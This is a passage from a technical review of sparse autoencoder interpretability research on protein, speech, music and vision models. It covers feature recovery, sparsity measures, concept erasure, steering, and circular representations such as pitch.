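Simon and Zou measured precision for each amino acid but recall for each region, so a feature gets full credit for a region if it is active anywhere inside it. One feature is active on just two positions in a type of enzyme region that is hundreds of amino acids long. It scores 1.0 on both recall and F1 under this rule, but would score 0.011 and about 0.02 if recall were also measured for each amino acid. The rule may be reasonable for a feature that picks out a key site, but it makes a high score easier to reach.

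A control experiment shows that the rule can't explain the result. Simon and Zou trained SAEs on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. They found no features that matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds that tracked a single type of amino acid. An SAE can find similar single-token features in an untrained language model, where they can be mistaken for concepts. Because the single-amino-acid features didn't match Swiss-Prot concepts, the protein result is harder to get by accident than a good labelling score on text.

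Model size also matters. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares SAEs on the smallest ESM-2, with 8 million parameters, and on a version with 3 billion. Both models use the same 20 amino acids as tokens, and the SAEs had the same number of features, with 100 active at a time. The large model's features matched 233 of 476 concepts (49 per cent), and the small model's matched 72 or 95, depending on the type of SAE. Since the tokens were identical, the additional concepts must have come from what the model computes or from how well the SAE recovers it. SAE recovery may explain part of the difference, because the small model's activations have only 320 dimensions and the large model's have 2,560. By the earlier arithmetic, 100 active directions interfere much more in the small model (0.56 against 0.20).

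Other groups report similar findings. Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (*Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, 2025) had the language model Claude annotate their features with protein names, families and pathways, according to The Scientist's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*. Adams, Bai and colleagues (*From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, 2025) found some features that apply to proteins generally and others that are specific to one family. However, Liu, Lei and colleagues (*ProtSAE*, 2025) write that ordinary SAEs on protein models often mix several concepts in one feature, so they add biological labels to the training to separate them.

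The protein results refute the strong form of the premise, that SAEs need meaningful tokens. But amino acids are discrete, so only work on continuous latents can settle whether SAEs need discrete tokens.

They also don't show that SAEs would do as well on units that are hard to inspect and replace. Biologists routinely change single amino acids in the laboratory, and one change can have a large effect. Sickle-cell disease, for example, is caused by a single amino acid change in haemoglobin. No comparable experiment or effect is known for a single EnCodec code.

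No one could have named the protein features just by reading the amino-acid letters. Simon and Zou relied on annotations from the Swiss-Prot database, and they also gave these to Claude when they had it describe features automatically. Even so, Swiss-Prot concepts accounted for less than a fifth of the features across layers. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, which applies SAEs to small antibody fragments, reports that naming features still depends heavily on manual work by experts. Transcripts aligned with the recording could fill Swiss-Prot's role for speech, and scores could do so for some music, but neither describes what makes one violin sound different from another.

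## How many features are active at once

The protein results show that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can work on tokens that mean little by themselves. But an SAE must also reconstruct each activation from a few features, and several research groups report that this is harder for audio and images than for text. Their evidence concerns different kinds of sparsity.

### Activity, concentration and the choice of k

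L0 is the number of features active at one position. It doesn't measure concentration, which is how few features hold the information about one concept. A speech model could have 10 active features in every frame and still spread the information about a speaker's accent over 1,000 features, if different frames activate different ones. An image model could have 500 active features at one position, with only one marking the presence of a dog.

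With k = 50, a TopK or BatchTopK SAE has about 50 active features per position whether the input is speech, photographs or random noise. An L0 of 50 is therefore informative only alongside the explained variance.

The choice of k, the number of features allowed to be active at once, also affects how concentrated a concept looks. *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* (2025) trained TopK SAEs with 2,048 features on four audio encoders, using ten hours of singing, and averaged the activations over time to get one vector per recording. For one encoder, a classifier identified singing techniques such as vibrato about as well with 102 features active as it did from the original activations, and its accuracy dropped sharply only at 20. As k fell, voice qualities such as pitch also became predictable from fewer features. This is expected, because an SAE that keeps the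 same information with fewer active features has to put more of it in each one. A concept may therefore look concentrated partly because the researcher chose a small k.

A small k isn't necessarily better, either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found on artificial data that L0, the number of features active at once, controls a trade-off between precision (a feature fires only when its concept is present) and recall (it fires whenever the concept is present).

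### SAEs on two speech encoders

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on all 12 encoder layers of HuBERT and of a small version of Whisper. Both models convert sound into internal vectors at 50 frames a second, and neither generates sound. Each SAE was trained on 500 million frames, or about 2,800 hours of audio, roughly 45 per cent music, 40 per cent speech and 15 per cent other sounds. The activations have 768 entries and each SAE has 6,144 features, eight times as many. The researchers tried values of k from 25 to 200 and chose 50 as the best compromise between reconstruction and sparsity. Because they chose this value, it doesn't measure how sparse speech is.

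They also tried EnCodec, but left it out because its latent space was "not sufficiently sparse". They judged this by the number of features that ever became active, which was about the same as the number of dimensions in EnCodec's latents. This count covers the whole dataset and does not measure how many features are active in one frame. An SAE that uses no more directions than there are dimensions has found no superposition, but it may have trained badly. Unused features are also common in SAEs trained on text, and made up 65 per cent of the features in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE. The setting may also have been unfavourable, because an EnCodec latent has only 128 entries. If the researchers kept k at 50, the interference would be √(50/128) = 0.62, compared with 0.26 in HuBERT. Paek and colleagues did train SAEs on codec latents.

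If a model has a definite set of features, two SAEs trained from different random starting points should both find it. Aparin and colleagues checked this by comparing when features fire. Two features match if the frames on which both fire make up more than half of the frames on which either does. The abstract reports that over 50 per cent of features are consistent across seeds. The detailed results are more mixed. This table gives the percentage of HuBERT features that had a match in the second SAE:

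| Audio used for the comparison | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 7 | 29 | 48 | 70 | 51 |
| Music | 6 | 25 | 41 | 55 | 37 |
| Other sounds | 7 | 23 | 37 | 44 | 30 |

The share passes 50 per cent in two of the five layers on speech, in one on music and in none on other sounds. The comparison covers only HuBERT, because the researchers did not train a second set of SAEs on Whisper. These percentages may understate stability somewhat, since a feature that never fires cannot match anything. Even so, the claim holds for the later layers on speech but not for the early ones.

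Features that an SAE finds in one model also rarely appear in the other. At most 180 of HuBERT's 6,144 features had a match in Whisper at the same layer. Aparin and colleagues suggest this reflects differences in training, since HuBERT learned from untranscribed speech and Whisper from transcribed recordings in many languages.

### Detecting a concept and erasing it

To measure how concentrated the useful information is, Aparin and colleagues ranked features by how well they separate the classes in a task. They kept only the best features, rebuilt the activations from them and trained a classifier on the result. For tasks with two classes (male or female speaker, clean or noisy recording), the best 10 to 150 features captured most of the useful information. Accent and emotion, with five classes each, required 500 to 3,000 features.

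The researchers also ran the test in reverse, deleting the best features and keeping the rest. They had to delete about 2,000 features, a third of the total, to erase accent completely. They infer that speech information is redundant and distributed. But the figure of 10 to 150 features comes from the easier tasks. For accent, the number of features needed to do well is of the same order of magnitude as the number that must be deleted to erase it.

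Their experiment on recordings of five people saying the letters of the English alphabet shows the contrast more clearly. One or two features were enough to tell one vowel from the others, but the researchers had to delete 1,152 features, or 19 per cent of the total, to erase the letter "A". The other vowels stayed recognisable until the researchers had deleted more than 27 per cent, so the deletions were at least partly selective.

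A concept can be easy to detect and hard to erase because weak evidence adds up. Suppose two classes are equally common, and a feature's average strength differs between them by $d$ standard deviations. If the strengths follow a normal distribution within each class, the best possible classifier using that feature is right with probability $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A strong feature with $d = 4$ gives 98 per cent accuracy, and a weak one with $d = 0.1$ gives 52 per cent. But $n$ independent features of equal strength act like a single feature with a difference of $d\sqrt{n}$, so 1,000 of the weak ones have a combined difference of 3.16 and give 94 per cent accuracy. After someone deletes the strong feature, a newly trained classifier can still do almost as well by pooling the weak ones, in sound or any other modality.

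The number of deletions needed to erase a vowel also depends on the classifier. Aparin and colleagues retrained theirs after every deletion and did not limit its weights. When they used the standard version, which penalises large weights, the vowels disappeared after 160 to 400 deletions. They consider the larger figure from the unpenalised classifier more rigorous, because the penalty may keep a classifier from using information that is still there. But they acknowledge that the unpenalised classifier converges poorly, since there are more features than training recordings. The true number could lie anywhere between the two classifiers' results.

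In the same study, one HuBERT feature detected whispering with an F1 score of 0.6, and several features in both models tracked laughter, sighs or sneezes. No single feature reliably detected breathing or animal sounds.

The researchers also assigned a phoneme (a basic speech sound) to each feature that fired mostly on that phoneme, and counted a frame as correct if at least one active feature had the right phoneme. The last layer reached an accuracy of 0.92 in Whisper and 0.89 in HuBERT. The rule is lenient because about 50 features are active per frame and only one has to be right. If all 50 had random labels from a set of 40 equally common phonemes, the accuracy would be 1 − (39/40)<sup>50</sup>, or 0.72. With 10 labelled features active, it would be 0.22. It is hard to tell how impressive 0.92 is without knowing how many labelled features are typically active.

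### Whether text needs fewer features

Aparin and colleagues write that erasing a speech concept takes hundreds to thousands of features, whereas tens are enough to remove gender or occupation from a text model. They attribute the difference to the redundancy of speech and to phonetic information being distributed. They cite *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) for the text figure, but that study tried to make two small Gemma models fail multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and did not test gender or occupation.

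The method also differed, because Farrell and colleagues found that setting a feature to zero was ineffective. In one example, a feature for evolution and natural selection was active on the correct answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature at zero, the model still gave that answer a probability above 0.99. It switched to a wrong answer, with equal confidence, only when the researchers forced the feature to about −20. Changing 10 to 20 features in this way suppressed much of the biology knowledge that the test measured. The researchers looked only at the model's answers and note that the knowledge is still in its weights. *SAEBench* (2025) later adopted the same kind of test.

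Spurious correlation removal, another part of SAEBench, uses text that does involve gender and occupation. Researchers train a classifier to recognise occupation from biased data, in which for example every doctor is male, so that it relies partly on gender. They then set the features most associated with gender to zero and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) specifies that they don't retrain the classifier afterwards. For an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, Chanin obtained an average score of 0.17 with 10 features set to zero and 0.35 with 500.

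| What researchers removed | Features changed | How they tested the removal |
|---|---|---|
| The spoken letter "A" | 1,152 of 6,144, deleted | A new classifier after each deletion |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 10 to 20 of about 16,000, pushed below zero | The language model's own answers |
| Gender or occupation in text | 10 or 500 of about 65,000, set to zero | The old classifier, without retraining |

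The speech test is the strictest of these, because a new classifier can use whatever information remains. Even on the easier test for text, removing 500 features undid only about a third of the bias. Chanin found that spurious correlation removal is one of two tests whose scores can fall as an SAE trains, so these low scores don't prove that text is as redundant as speech. But they don't support the idea that tens of features are enough. A fair comparison would require deleting features from a text SAE and retraining a classifier after each deletion, as Aparin and colleagues did for vowels.

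### Steering Whisper with a hundred features or fewer

The closest audio counterpart to the biology experiment is an attempt to stop Whisper from transcribing speech when a recording contains none, as it sometimes does. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues trained a classifier to predict these false detections from SAE features. They took the 100 most predictive features and shifted each in the opposite direction while Whisper ran. Across three collections of non-speech audio, the average false-detection rate fell from 0.37 to 0.11. The word error rate on real speech rose from 5.1 to 5.5 per cent.

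Part of the improvement came from running Whisper on the SAE's reconstruction, which lowered the average to 0.30 without any steering. Most of that drop came from one collection of background noise, where the rate fell from 0.51 to 0.36, and the researchers have no explanation for it. Stronger steering nearly eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate on real speech to 98 per cent.

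In a follow-up, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) needed even fewer features. They used a broader definition of hallucination, counting every non-speech recording that gets past Whisper's own filters. Steering 25 features in the small model cut the rate from 72.6 to 14.1 per cent. In the much larger large-v3 model, steering 10 features at each of two layers cut it from 86.9 to 27.3 per cent. Adding a single direction to the raw activations worked less well. In the small model, the best such setting, which changed three layers, left the rate at 40.6 per cent.

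The same 50 to 100 features predicted false detections about as well as the full set, so this behaviour is fairly concentrated, unlike accent. Changing a model's output seems to take a similar number of features in speech and text, with 10 to 100 for Whisper and 10 to 20 for the biology questions.

Both interventions also had side effects. Farrell and colleagues found that theirs hurt performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than an existing fine-tuning method did. In the Whisper follow-up, the character error rate on one set of Chinese recordings rose from 22 to 79 per cent in the small model and from 9 to 60 per cent in the large one. The SAE's reconstruction alone had already made Chinese transcription worse, probably because the SAE was not trained on Chinese speech.

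*Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) compared audio and text processing within the same model, using language models that accept both. It looked for circuits, small sets of components that can produce a behaviour without the rest. It kept a fixed share of the components, replaced the activity of all others with activity from a contrasting input, and measured how much of the original behaviour survived. With 10 per cent of the components, audio circuits generally preserved less than text circuits. This is some evidence for the view of Aparin and colleagues that audio processing is more distributed, and it avoids most of the problems with their comparison. But the study counts model components rather than SAE features, so it can't show how many features a concept needs.

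### Training matters as well as modality

Audio models also differ from one another. *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, a 2026 audit of seven audio encoders by Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, found that CLAP-HTSAT concentrates the evidence for a label in about eight SAE features on average. Speech encoders spread it over more features, which also had more mixed meanings. CLAP models learn to match sounds with written descriptions, so their training rewards separating the things that people name. Training a speech encoder doesn't reward this for most sounds. If that explains the difference, poor concentration comes partly from what a model was trained to do, much as the readability of codec codes did.

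The audit also tested transcoders, which here predict one layer's activations from those of the layer before. The best predictions explained 99.8 per cent of the variance. Yet in the small Whisper model, none of the routes the transcoders found between layers was specific to a single class. Across all transitions between layers, the correlation between explained variance and monosemanticity (how far each feature responds to a single class) was only 0.123, so explained variance accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in monosemanticity. Korznikov and colleagues found on artificial data that good reconstruction does not guarantee good features, and the same seems to be true of audio.

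Batra and colleagues also found that when they corrupted the sound, Whisper's overall activations kept roughly the same direction, but the SAE features that the classifier relied on stopped firing. The classifier's score dropped more than it did with any other encoder. A hard limit on the number of active features could cause this. If two features score 1.02 and 1.00 and only one can be active, a change of 0.03 is enough to replace one with the other, even though the activation has hardly moved. This should happen often when many features have similar scores.

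### Hundreds of features for a patch of an image

The largest reported differences in L0 are between text and images. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each one as a token. The version of CLIP in these studies uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, about 50 per image. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports 300 to 700 active features per patch, compared with 20 to 50 per token in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), from largely the same group, gives similar figures of more than 500 for CLIP and 12 to 74 for GPT-2. It also reports 507 to 1,105 for DINO, a vision model trained without any text, so CLIP's training on captions is not the cause of the high counts.

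The L0 of these SAEs depends on how large an L1 penalty the researchers choose. In *Prisma*, most SAEs trained only on patches had a tiny penalty and explained 99 per cent of the variance with 750 to 1,000 active features. CLIP's activations have 768 entries, so rebuilding one exactly never takes more than 768 directions, and an SAE that uses 1,000 does not give a sparse description.

The SAE for one layer in the same set had a much larger penalty, and it explained 72 per cent of the variance with 89 features per patch. When CLIP ran on the reconstruction, it kept about 99 per cent of that layer's contribution to its performance. Templeton and colleagues accepted SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet that explained at least 65 per cent of the variance with just under 300 active features. By that standard, an SAE doesn't need hundreds of active features to reconstruct an image patch.

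Some of the gap is probably real, though. Joseph and colleagues say their vision SAEs produce reconstructions comparable in quality to those of language SAEs. But when they trained SAEs that allow only 64 or 128 active features per position, many of the resulting features still had several unrelated meanings. They take this as a sign that images may need more active features per position.

As with speech, a high L0 doesn't mean that every concept is spread across many features. CLIP can misclassify an object that has writing on it, for example by labelling a photograph as a tiger because the word "tiger" appears on it. Joseph and colleagues reduced this error by suppressing 495 of 49,152 features, about 1 per cent. Accuracy on one test set rose from 0.54 to 0.79, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.7 percentage points. They selected the features with a similarity threshold and did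 not look for the smallest set that works, so fewer might be enough.

### Counting per unit of content

One reply is that a patch contains more content than a word does. It might show an eye, some fur, a shadow and part of a fence, each of which warrants its own feature. On this view, L0 should be compared per unit of content rather than per position.

Two findings fit this explanation. Patches near the centre of an image, where photographers tend to place their subject, have a higher L0 than those at the edge. In the singing study, voice qualities with higher entropy (less predictable values) needed more features.

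The best evidence comes from CLIP's class token, an extra position that starts out identical for every image and gradually accumulates a summary of the image. In *Prisma*'s SAEs for all positions, the class token has 40 active features after the first layer and 1,189 after the last. The average over all positions rises much less, from 1,111 to 1,405. The penalty and the explained variance are nearly the same at both layers, so the class token's increase most likely reflects the information it has accumulated.

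This idea is harder to quantify. *Prisma* points out that CLIP divides an image into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 handles up to 1,024 tokens, roughly 20 times as many. Dividing an L0 of 500 by 20 gives 25 features, which is within the range for GPT-2. This calculation assumes that one image contains as much information as 1,024 tokens of text, but 1,024 is just the longest input GPT-2 accepts. If its designers had doubled that limit, the adjusted L0 of images would have halved, even though the images and text were the same.

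Bits are a less arbitrary unit. A GPT-2 token carries at most about 16 bits, because the vocabulary has some 50,000 entries. A HuBERT frame lasts 20 milliseconds, which EnCodec would encode in 120 bits at 6 kilobits a second. A patch of 1,024 pixels takes very roughly 1,000 bits in a compressed photograph.

| | GPT-2 token | HuBERT frame | CLIP patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features | 35 | 50 (set by k) | 500 |
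| Approximate bits | 16 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Active features per bit | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

By this measure, sound and images are sparser than text. But many of those bits describe noise and fine texture that an encoder may discard, so the measure overstates how sparse they are. Counting active features per text token reverses the result for speech. At 50 frames a second, HuBERT has 2,500 active features a second, and ordinary speech has three or four text tokens a second. HuBERT therefore has about 700 active features per token, roughly 20 times as many as GPT-2. This count overstates how dense speech is, because many of these are the same feature staying active from one frame to the next. Speech is several times sparser than text or many times denser, depending on the unit.

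For an SAE, the number of active features per activation matters because features active in the same vector interfere with each other, however much content that vector represents. The version of GPT-2 in this comparison also has activations with 768 entries, so 35 active features produce a stray signal of √(35/768) = 0.21, and 500 produce 0.81. Understanding one patch also means reading all 500 features. The content argument can explain why L0 is high for images, but it doesn't make the features easier to separate or read.

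If a patch needs many features because it contains a lot of visual information, smaller patches should need fewer at the same explained variance. *Prisma* leaves testing the effect of patch size to later work. Smaller patches might not reduce the number much, because attention lets every position collect information from the rest of the image. Even the class token, which covers no pixels, has more than a thousand active features.

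## Whether graded qualities such as pitch behave like directions

The number of features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs also depends on the shape of the quality it represents. An SAE adds up directions, which suits qualities that increase along a line, such as loudness and tempo. Pitch is harder to represent this way because it varies continuously but also repeats. Doubling a note's frequency gives the note an octave higher, which has the same name and sounds similar to many listeners.

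A concept that behaves like a direction can be described by one number, its distance along a line in activation space, but other concepts need several. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call these multidimensional features in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, where "feature" means anything a model represents, not just an SAE direction. By their definition, a concept doesn't qualify if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude may not qualify, since each could be a direction of its own. Points on a circle do, because fixing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

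A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, such as a circle or a sphere, inside a space that may have many more dimensions. Music psychologists often picture pitch as a helix. Height on the helix represents pitch height (how high the note is), and the angle represents pitch class (C, C sharp, D and so on, regardless of octave).

### Points on a circle

Pitch class can be represented as a circle of radius 1, with C at 0° and each semitone 30° further round. An SAE with one active feature approximates each point by scaling the nearest of its directions. If that direction is an angle $\delta$ away, the best strength is $\cos\delta$ and the squared error is $\sin^2\delta$. With four evenly spaced directions, the worst points are 45° from the nearest one, and the squared error there is 50 per cent of the squared length. The average over the circle is 18 per cent. With 12 evenly spaced directions,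 the worst points are 15° away, and the error falls to 6.7 per cent there and 2.3 per cent on average.

Two active neighbours remove the error completely. If they are an angle $\Delta$ apart and the point is $\delta$ from the first, their strengths are

$$z_1 = \frac{\sin(\Delta-\delta)}{\sin\Delta}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{\sin\delta}{\sin\Delta}$$

With 12 directions, a pitch halfway between C and C sharp activates both features at 0.52. As a singer glides upwards from C to C sharp, the C feature fades and the C sharp feature grows. The features explain 100 per cent of the variance, but neither represents pitch as a whole, and someone who inspected only one of them would not discover that the pitches form a circle.

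An SAE could also rebuild the whole circle from two features. With a decoder bias of (−1, −1) and feature directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), a pitch at angle $\theta$ has strengths $1+\cos\theta$ and $1+\sin\theta$. Both features are active at almost every pitch, so only their strengths identify the pitch, which is coding by strength. The 12-feature solution relies mostly on coding by position, meaning a feature's place in the SAE's list rather than a moment in the sound.

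The L1 penalty favours the 12-direction solution because its strengths add up to about 1.02 on average, compared with 2 for the two-feature solution. Engels and colleagues argue more generally that a sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from using the same two features everywhere, so the SAE tends to learn many features in the same plane.

### Pitch and other graded qualities inside audio models

Some graded qualities of speech behave like directions. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, added and subtracted the average activations for speech sounds. The sounds "d" and "t" differ mainly in voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds, and so do "b" and "p". Subtracting "t" from "d" and adding the result to "p" should therefore give roughly "b". The researchers counted a success if the result was closer to real examples of "b" than other sounds were, though not as close as two examples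 of "b" are to each other. In the last layer of HuBERT, 94 per cent of these analogies succeeded. None succeeded with a spectrogram, a plain map of the frequencies in a sound.

They then added different amounts of each direction to the activations of WavLM, a similar speech model, and turned the results back into sound. For all eight qualities they measured, including voicing and nasality, the acoustics changed steadily in the expected way, though not always in proportion to the amount added.

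A speaker's overall pitch also behaves approximately like a direction. In *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) averaged speech models' activations over each utterance and found the direction along which the averages vary most. This direction tracks pitch and related characteristics such as gender, and they could change these characteristics by moving the activations along it.

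*Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) reports that absolute pitch is easiest to recover from the low layers of the speech models HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. Pitch relative to the speaker's usual range can be recovered almost equally well from all 12 layers, with scores of 0.80 to 0.86.

For music, the most direct test of pitch as a single direction is in *Latent Space Disentanglement via Activation Steering for Interpretable Attribute Control* (Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues, 2026). It uses the Multitrack Music Transformer, which generates lists of notes instead of sound. The researchers subtracted the model's average activation on low-pitched passages from its average on high-pitched ones, then added multiples of the difference while the model ran. A straight-line fit accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in average pitch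 and 86 per cent in average note length.

The line fits less well at the extremes. Its slope of 13.35 semitones per unit predicts a shift of about 27 semitones for two units in either direction, but the actual shifts were 15.5 semitones up and 29 down. The directions for pitch and note length also overlap, with an average cosine of 0.49, so moving along either one affects both qualities.

These results all concern how high the pitch is, which is the straight part of the helix. In *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?*, Yagi, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) looked for the circular part. They fed two music generators, Jukebox and MusicGen, 36 notes covering three octaves on each of 92 synthesised instruments. They averaged the activations over each note, found the five directions along which these averages varied most, and fitted a helix to the points in every combination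 of three of those directions. Their score is the inverse of the mean squared distance from the helix, so a higher score means a closer fit. The score averaged 2.28 across instruments in Jukebox and 1.16 in MusicGen, compared with 0.37 for random points.

Random points are an easy baseline to beat, because each instrument's score is the best of ten choices of directions in every layer (Jukebox has 72 layers), and any smooth curve should fit better than random points. Even pure tones, which contain a single frequency, scored 0.62 in Jukebox, although Yagi and colleagues conclude that pure tones form no helix.

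The clearest helices came from sounds made of frequencies spaced octaves apart. The best artificial sound scored 7.7 and combined frequencies at a half, one, two, four and eight times that of the note. Such a note shares four of its five frequencies with the note an octave higher, so the two sounds are physically similar before any model processes them. Yagi and colleagues leave open whether the helix arises in the transformer or earlier. The helix's shape also depends on the instrument, and on a clean electric guitar it turned twice per octave instead of once.

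Grasse and Tata (2026), in *Musical Training, but not Mere Exposure to Music*, compared the activations for every pair of notes in five pretrained models that analyse sound, including one trained on music. All five reflected pitch height, but none showed octave similarity. Training two of them further on 460 hours of speech and 460 hours of music did not produce octave similarity, but training them to transcribe piano recordings did.

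The two studies may be compatible, because Grasse and Tata compared whole activations, whereas Yagi and colleagues searched for the three directions that best show a helix. A circle could appear in those three directions but be too small to affect the overall similarity between notes.

### Text has circles too

Language models also represent some concepts as circles. Engels and colleagues grouped SAE features that point in similar directions, then rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months appeared in order around circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to compute, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. The SAEs captured each circle as a group of features, and the circle can't be recognised from any one of them alone.

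The weekday circle may still suit an SAE better than pitch does. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) moved activations in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B around the weekday circle at a constant speed. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Steering in layers near the output gave smoother changes. Adding a time of day to a sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3° along the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. In almost 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the activations formed seven clusters, with none between them.

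Seven features could describe seven clusters with little loss, but the human voice glides through intermediate pitches. A piano has a fixed set of notes, so its pitches are more like separate clusters. Yagi and colleagues tested only whole semitones, so their helix could be 36 separate points. Feeding the generators a slow glide between two notes would show whether the activations also move continuously.

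Text also has continuous concepts. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements for temperature, age and colour in Llama-3.1-8B. Graded qualities are more common in sound, however, because nearly every moment of music has a pitch and a loudness, while only some sentences involve a graded quality.

### Each SAE design presupposes a geometry

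SAE designs differ in which shapes they can pick out. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) analyses this through a feature's receptive field, the set of activations on which it fires. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, a feature fires on one side of a flat boundary, so these designs assume that such a boundary can separate each concept from everything else. In a TopK SAE, a feature must also be among the k highest-scoring, so its receptive field is closer to a wedge around its direction. TopK therefore assumes that concepts differ in angle. It also assumes that they all need the same number of dimensions, because every activation gets the same number of features.

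Suppose angle on the circle represents pitch and distance from the centre represents loudness. The note C at any loudness is then a wedge that narrows towards the centre. A single ReLU feature can't isolate this wedge, because any straight cut that excludes a loud C sharp and a loud B also excludes a quiet C. A TopK SAE with one active feature can isolate it, because which feature is active depends on angle. Two ReLU features can also isolate it together, if a researcher counts only the points where both are active.

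*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the region where several ReLU features are all active is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points. "Medium loudness at any pitch" would be a ring in this picture, so no such combination of features can cover the ring without also including the quiet sounds in the middle.

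Hindupur and colleagues tested their analysis in four experiments. The first used clusters of points in two dimensions, and a straight line could separate only some of the clusters from the rest. ReLU and JumpReLU features detected separable clusters perfectly (an F1 score of 1) but never scored above 0.5 on inseparable ones. TopK features did fairly poorly on both.

The second experiment used five clusters that filled 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when the number of active features exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other designs adjusted the number of active features to the cluster.

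The last two experiments used activations from real networks: a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and the vision model DINOv2. In the transformer, different parts of speech needed different numbers of active features, and ReLU and JumpReLU detected some parts of speech poorly. In DINOv2, they detected some kinds of image much better than others.

The researchers also built an SAE called SpaDE to avoid both problems. Each feature has a prototype $w_i$, a point in activation space, and its strength depends on the distance from the activation to that point:

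$$z = \mathrm{Sparsemax}\left(-\beta\,\lVert x - w_i\rVert_2^2\right)$$

Sparsemax turns the feature scores into non-negative strengths that add up to 1, and sets the strengths of distant prototypes to exactly zero, so the number of active features can vary. $\beta$ controls how quickly strength falls with distance. SpaDE's best features scored 1 on both clusters in the first experiment and on the parts of speech, and it had the most specific features for every image class in DINOv2.

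On the pitch circle, SpaDE would still produce one feature per stretch of pitch. With 12 prototypes on the circle and a large enough $\beta$, a point halfway between two of them activates both at 0.5. If the decoder directions equal the prototypes, the reconstruction lies on the straight line between them, with a squared error of only 0.1 per cent.

SpaDE may also be poorly suited to sound. Hindupur and colleagues studied mutually exclusive concepts, but pitch, loudness and timbre occur together. Because the strengths of SpaDE's features must sum to 1, it might need prototypes for combinations, such as a loud C on a violin, whereas another SAE could add separate features for each quality. Hindupur and colleagues present SpaDE as an example of fitting the design to the data, not as the best SAE for every purpose.

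### How SAEs divide up a curve

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. It can capture the manifold with a small group of features that are active everywhere on it, as in the two-feature solution for the circle. It can shatter the manifold, so that separate features cover separate stretches. Or it can dilute the manifold across many overlapping features, so that no small group is enough to capture it.

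The first experiment used TopK SAEs trained on artificial activations made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active features. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with more, they became diluted.

Five SAE designs were then trained on Llama-3.1-8B, and only those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance were kept. These generally spread a concept over far more features than its manifold has dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs learned some features for the last digit, which fire every ten years, and others for the decade, much as musicians name a note by its pitch class and octave. Viewed alone, a last-digit feature would seem to respond to an odd set of years, such as 1904, 1914 and 1924.

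This geometry can make single-feature steering unreliable. If C is at (1, 0) on the circle, F sharp is opposite it at (−1, 0). Adding the C direction to F sharp at strength 1 gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which corresponds to no pitch. Adding it at strength 2 gives C. Adding it at strength 1 to D sharp, which is at (0, 1), gives (1, 1), which is halfway between C sharp and D but 41 per cent too far from the centre. Moving smoothly from one pitch to another means changing several features together.

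A circular arrangement could also explain why SAEs with different random starting points learn different features. Rotating all 12 directions on the circle by 10° produces different features that give an equally good reconstruction. This may partly explain why Aparin and colleagues found less stable features in HuBERT's early layers, where absolute pitch is easiest to recover, though no experiment has tested the connection.

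Researchers could look for groups of features after training. Engels and colleagues grouped features by direction, but Bhalla and colleagues found that this failed to separate those for colours, days and temperature. Grouping features by whether they fire together, or avoid firing together, worked better, though the comparison covered only three features per concept. This method also revealed a previously unknown manifold for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Its inventors consider the method a workaround until someone designs an SAE that uses manifolds as its basic units.

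A limit on active features can make a gradual change sudden, even when the quality being steered lies along a line. In *Closing the Loop*, Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026) steered the Multitrack Music Transformer through a TopK SAE that keeps 128 of its 4,096 features. They increased the steering from zero to make pitch rise gradually, but the SAE discarded the added features until they were strong enough to rank among the top 128, so the change was sudden. The researchers fixed this with a controller that keeps raising the steering until the SAE keeps the features. It reached about the same average pitch as constant steering with 62 per cent less intervention.

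### Accent in codec latents

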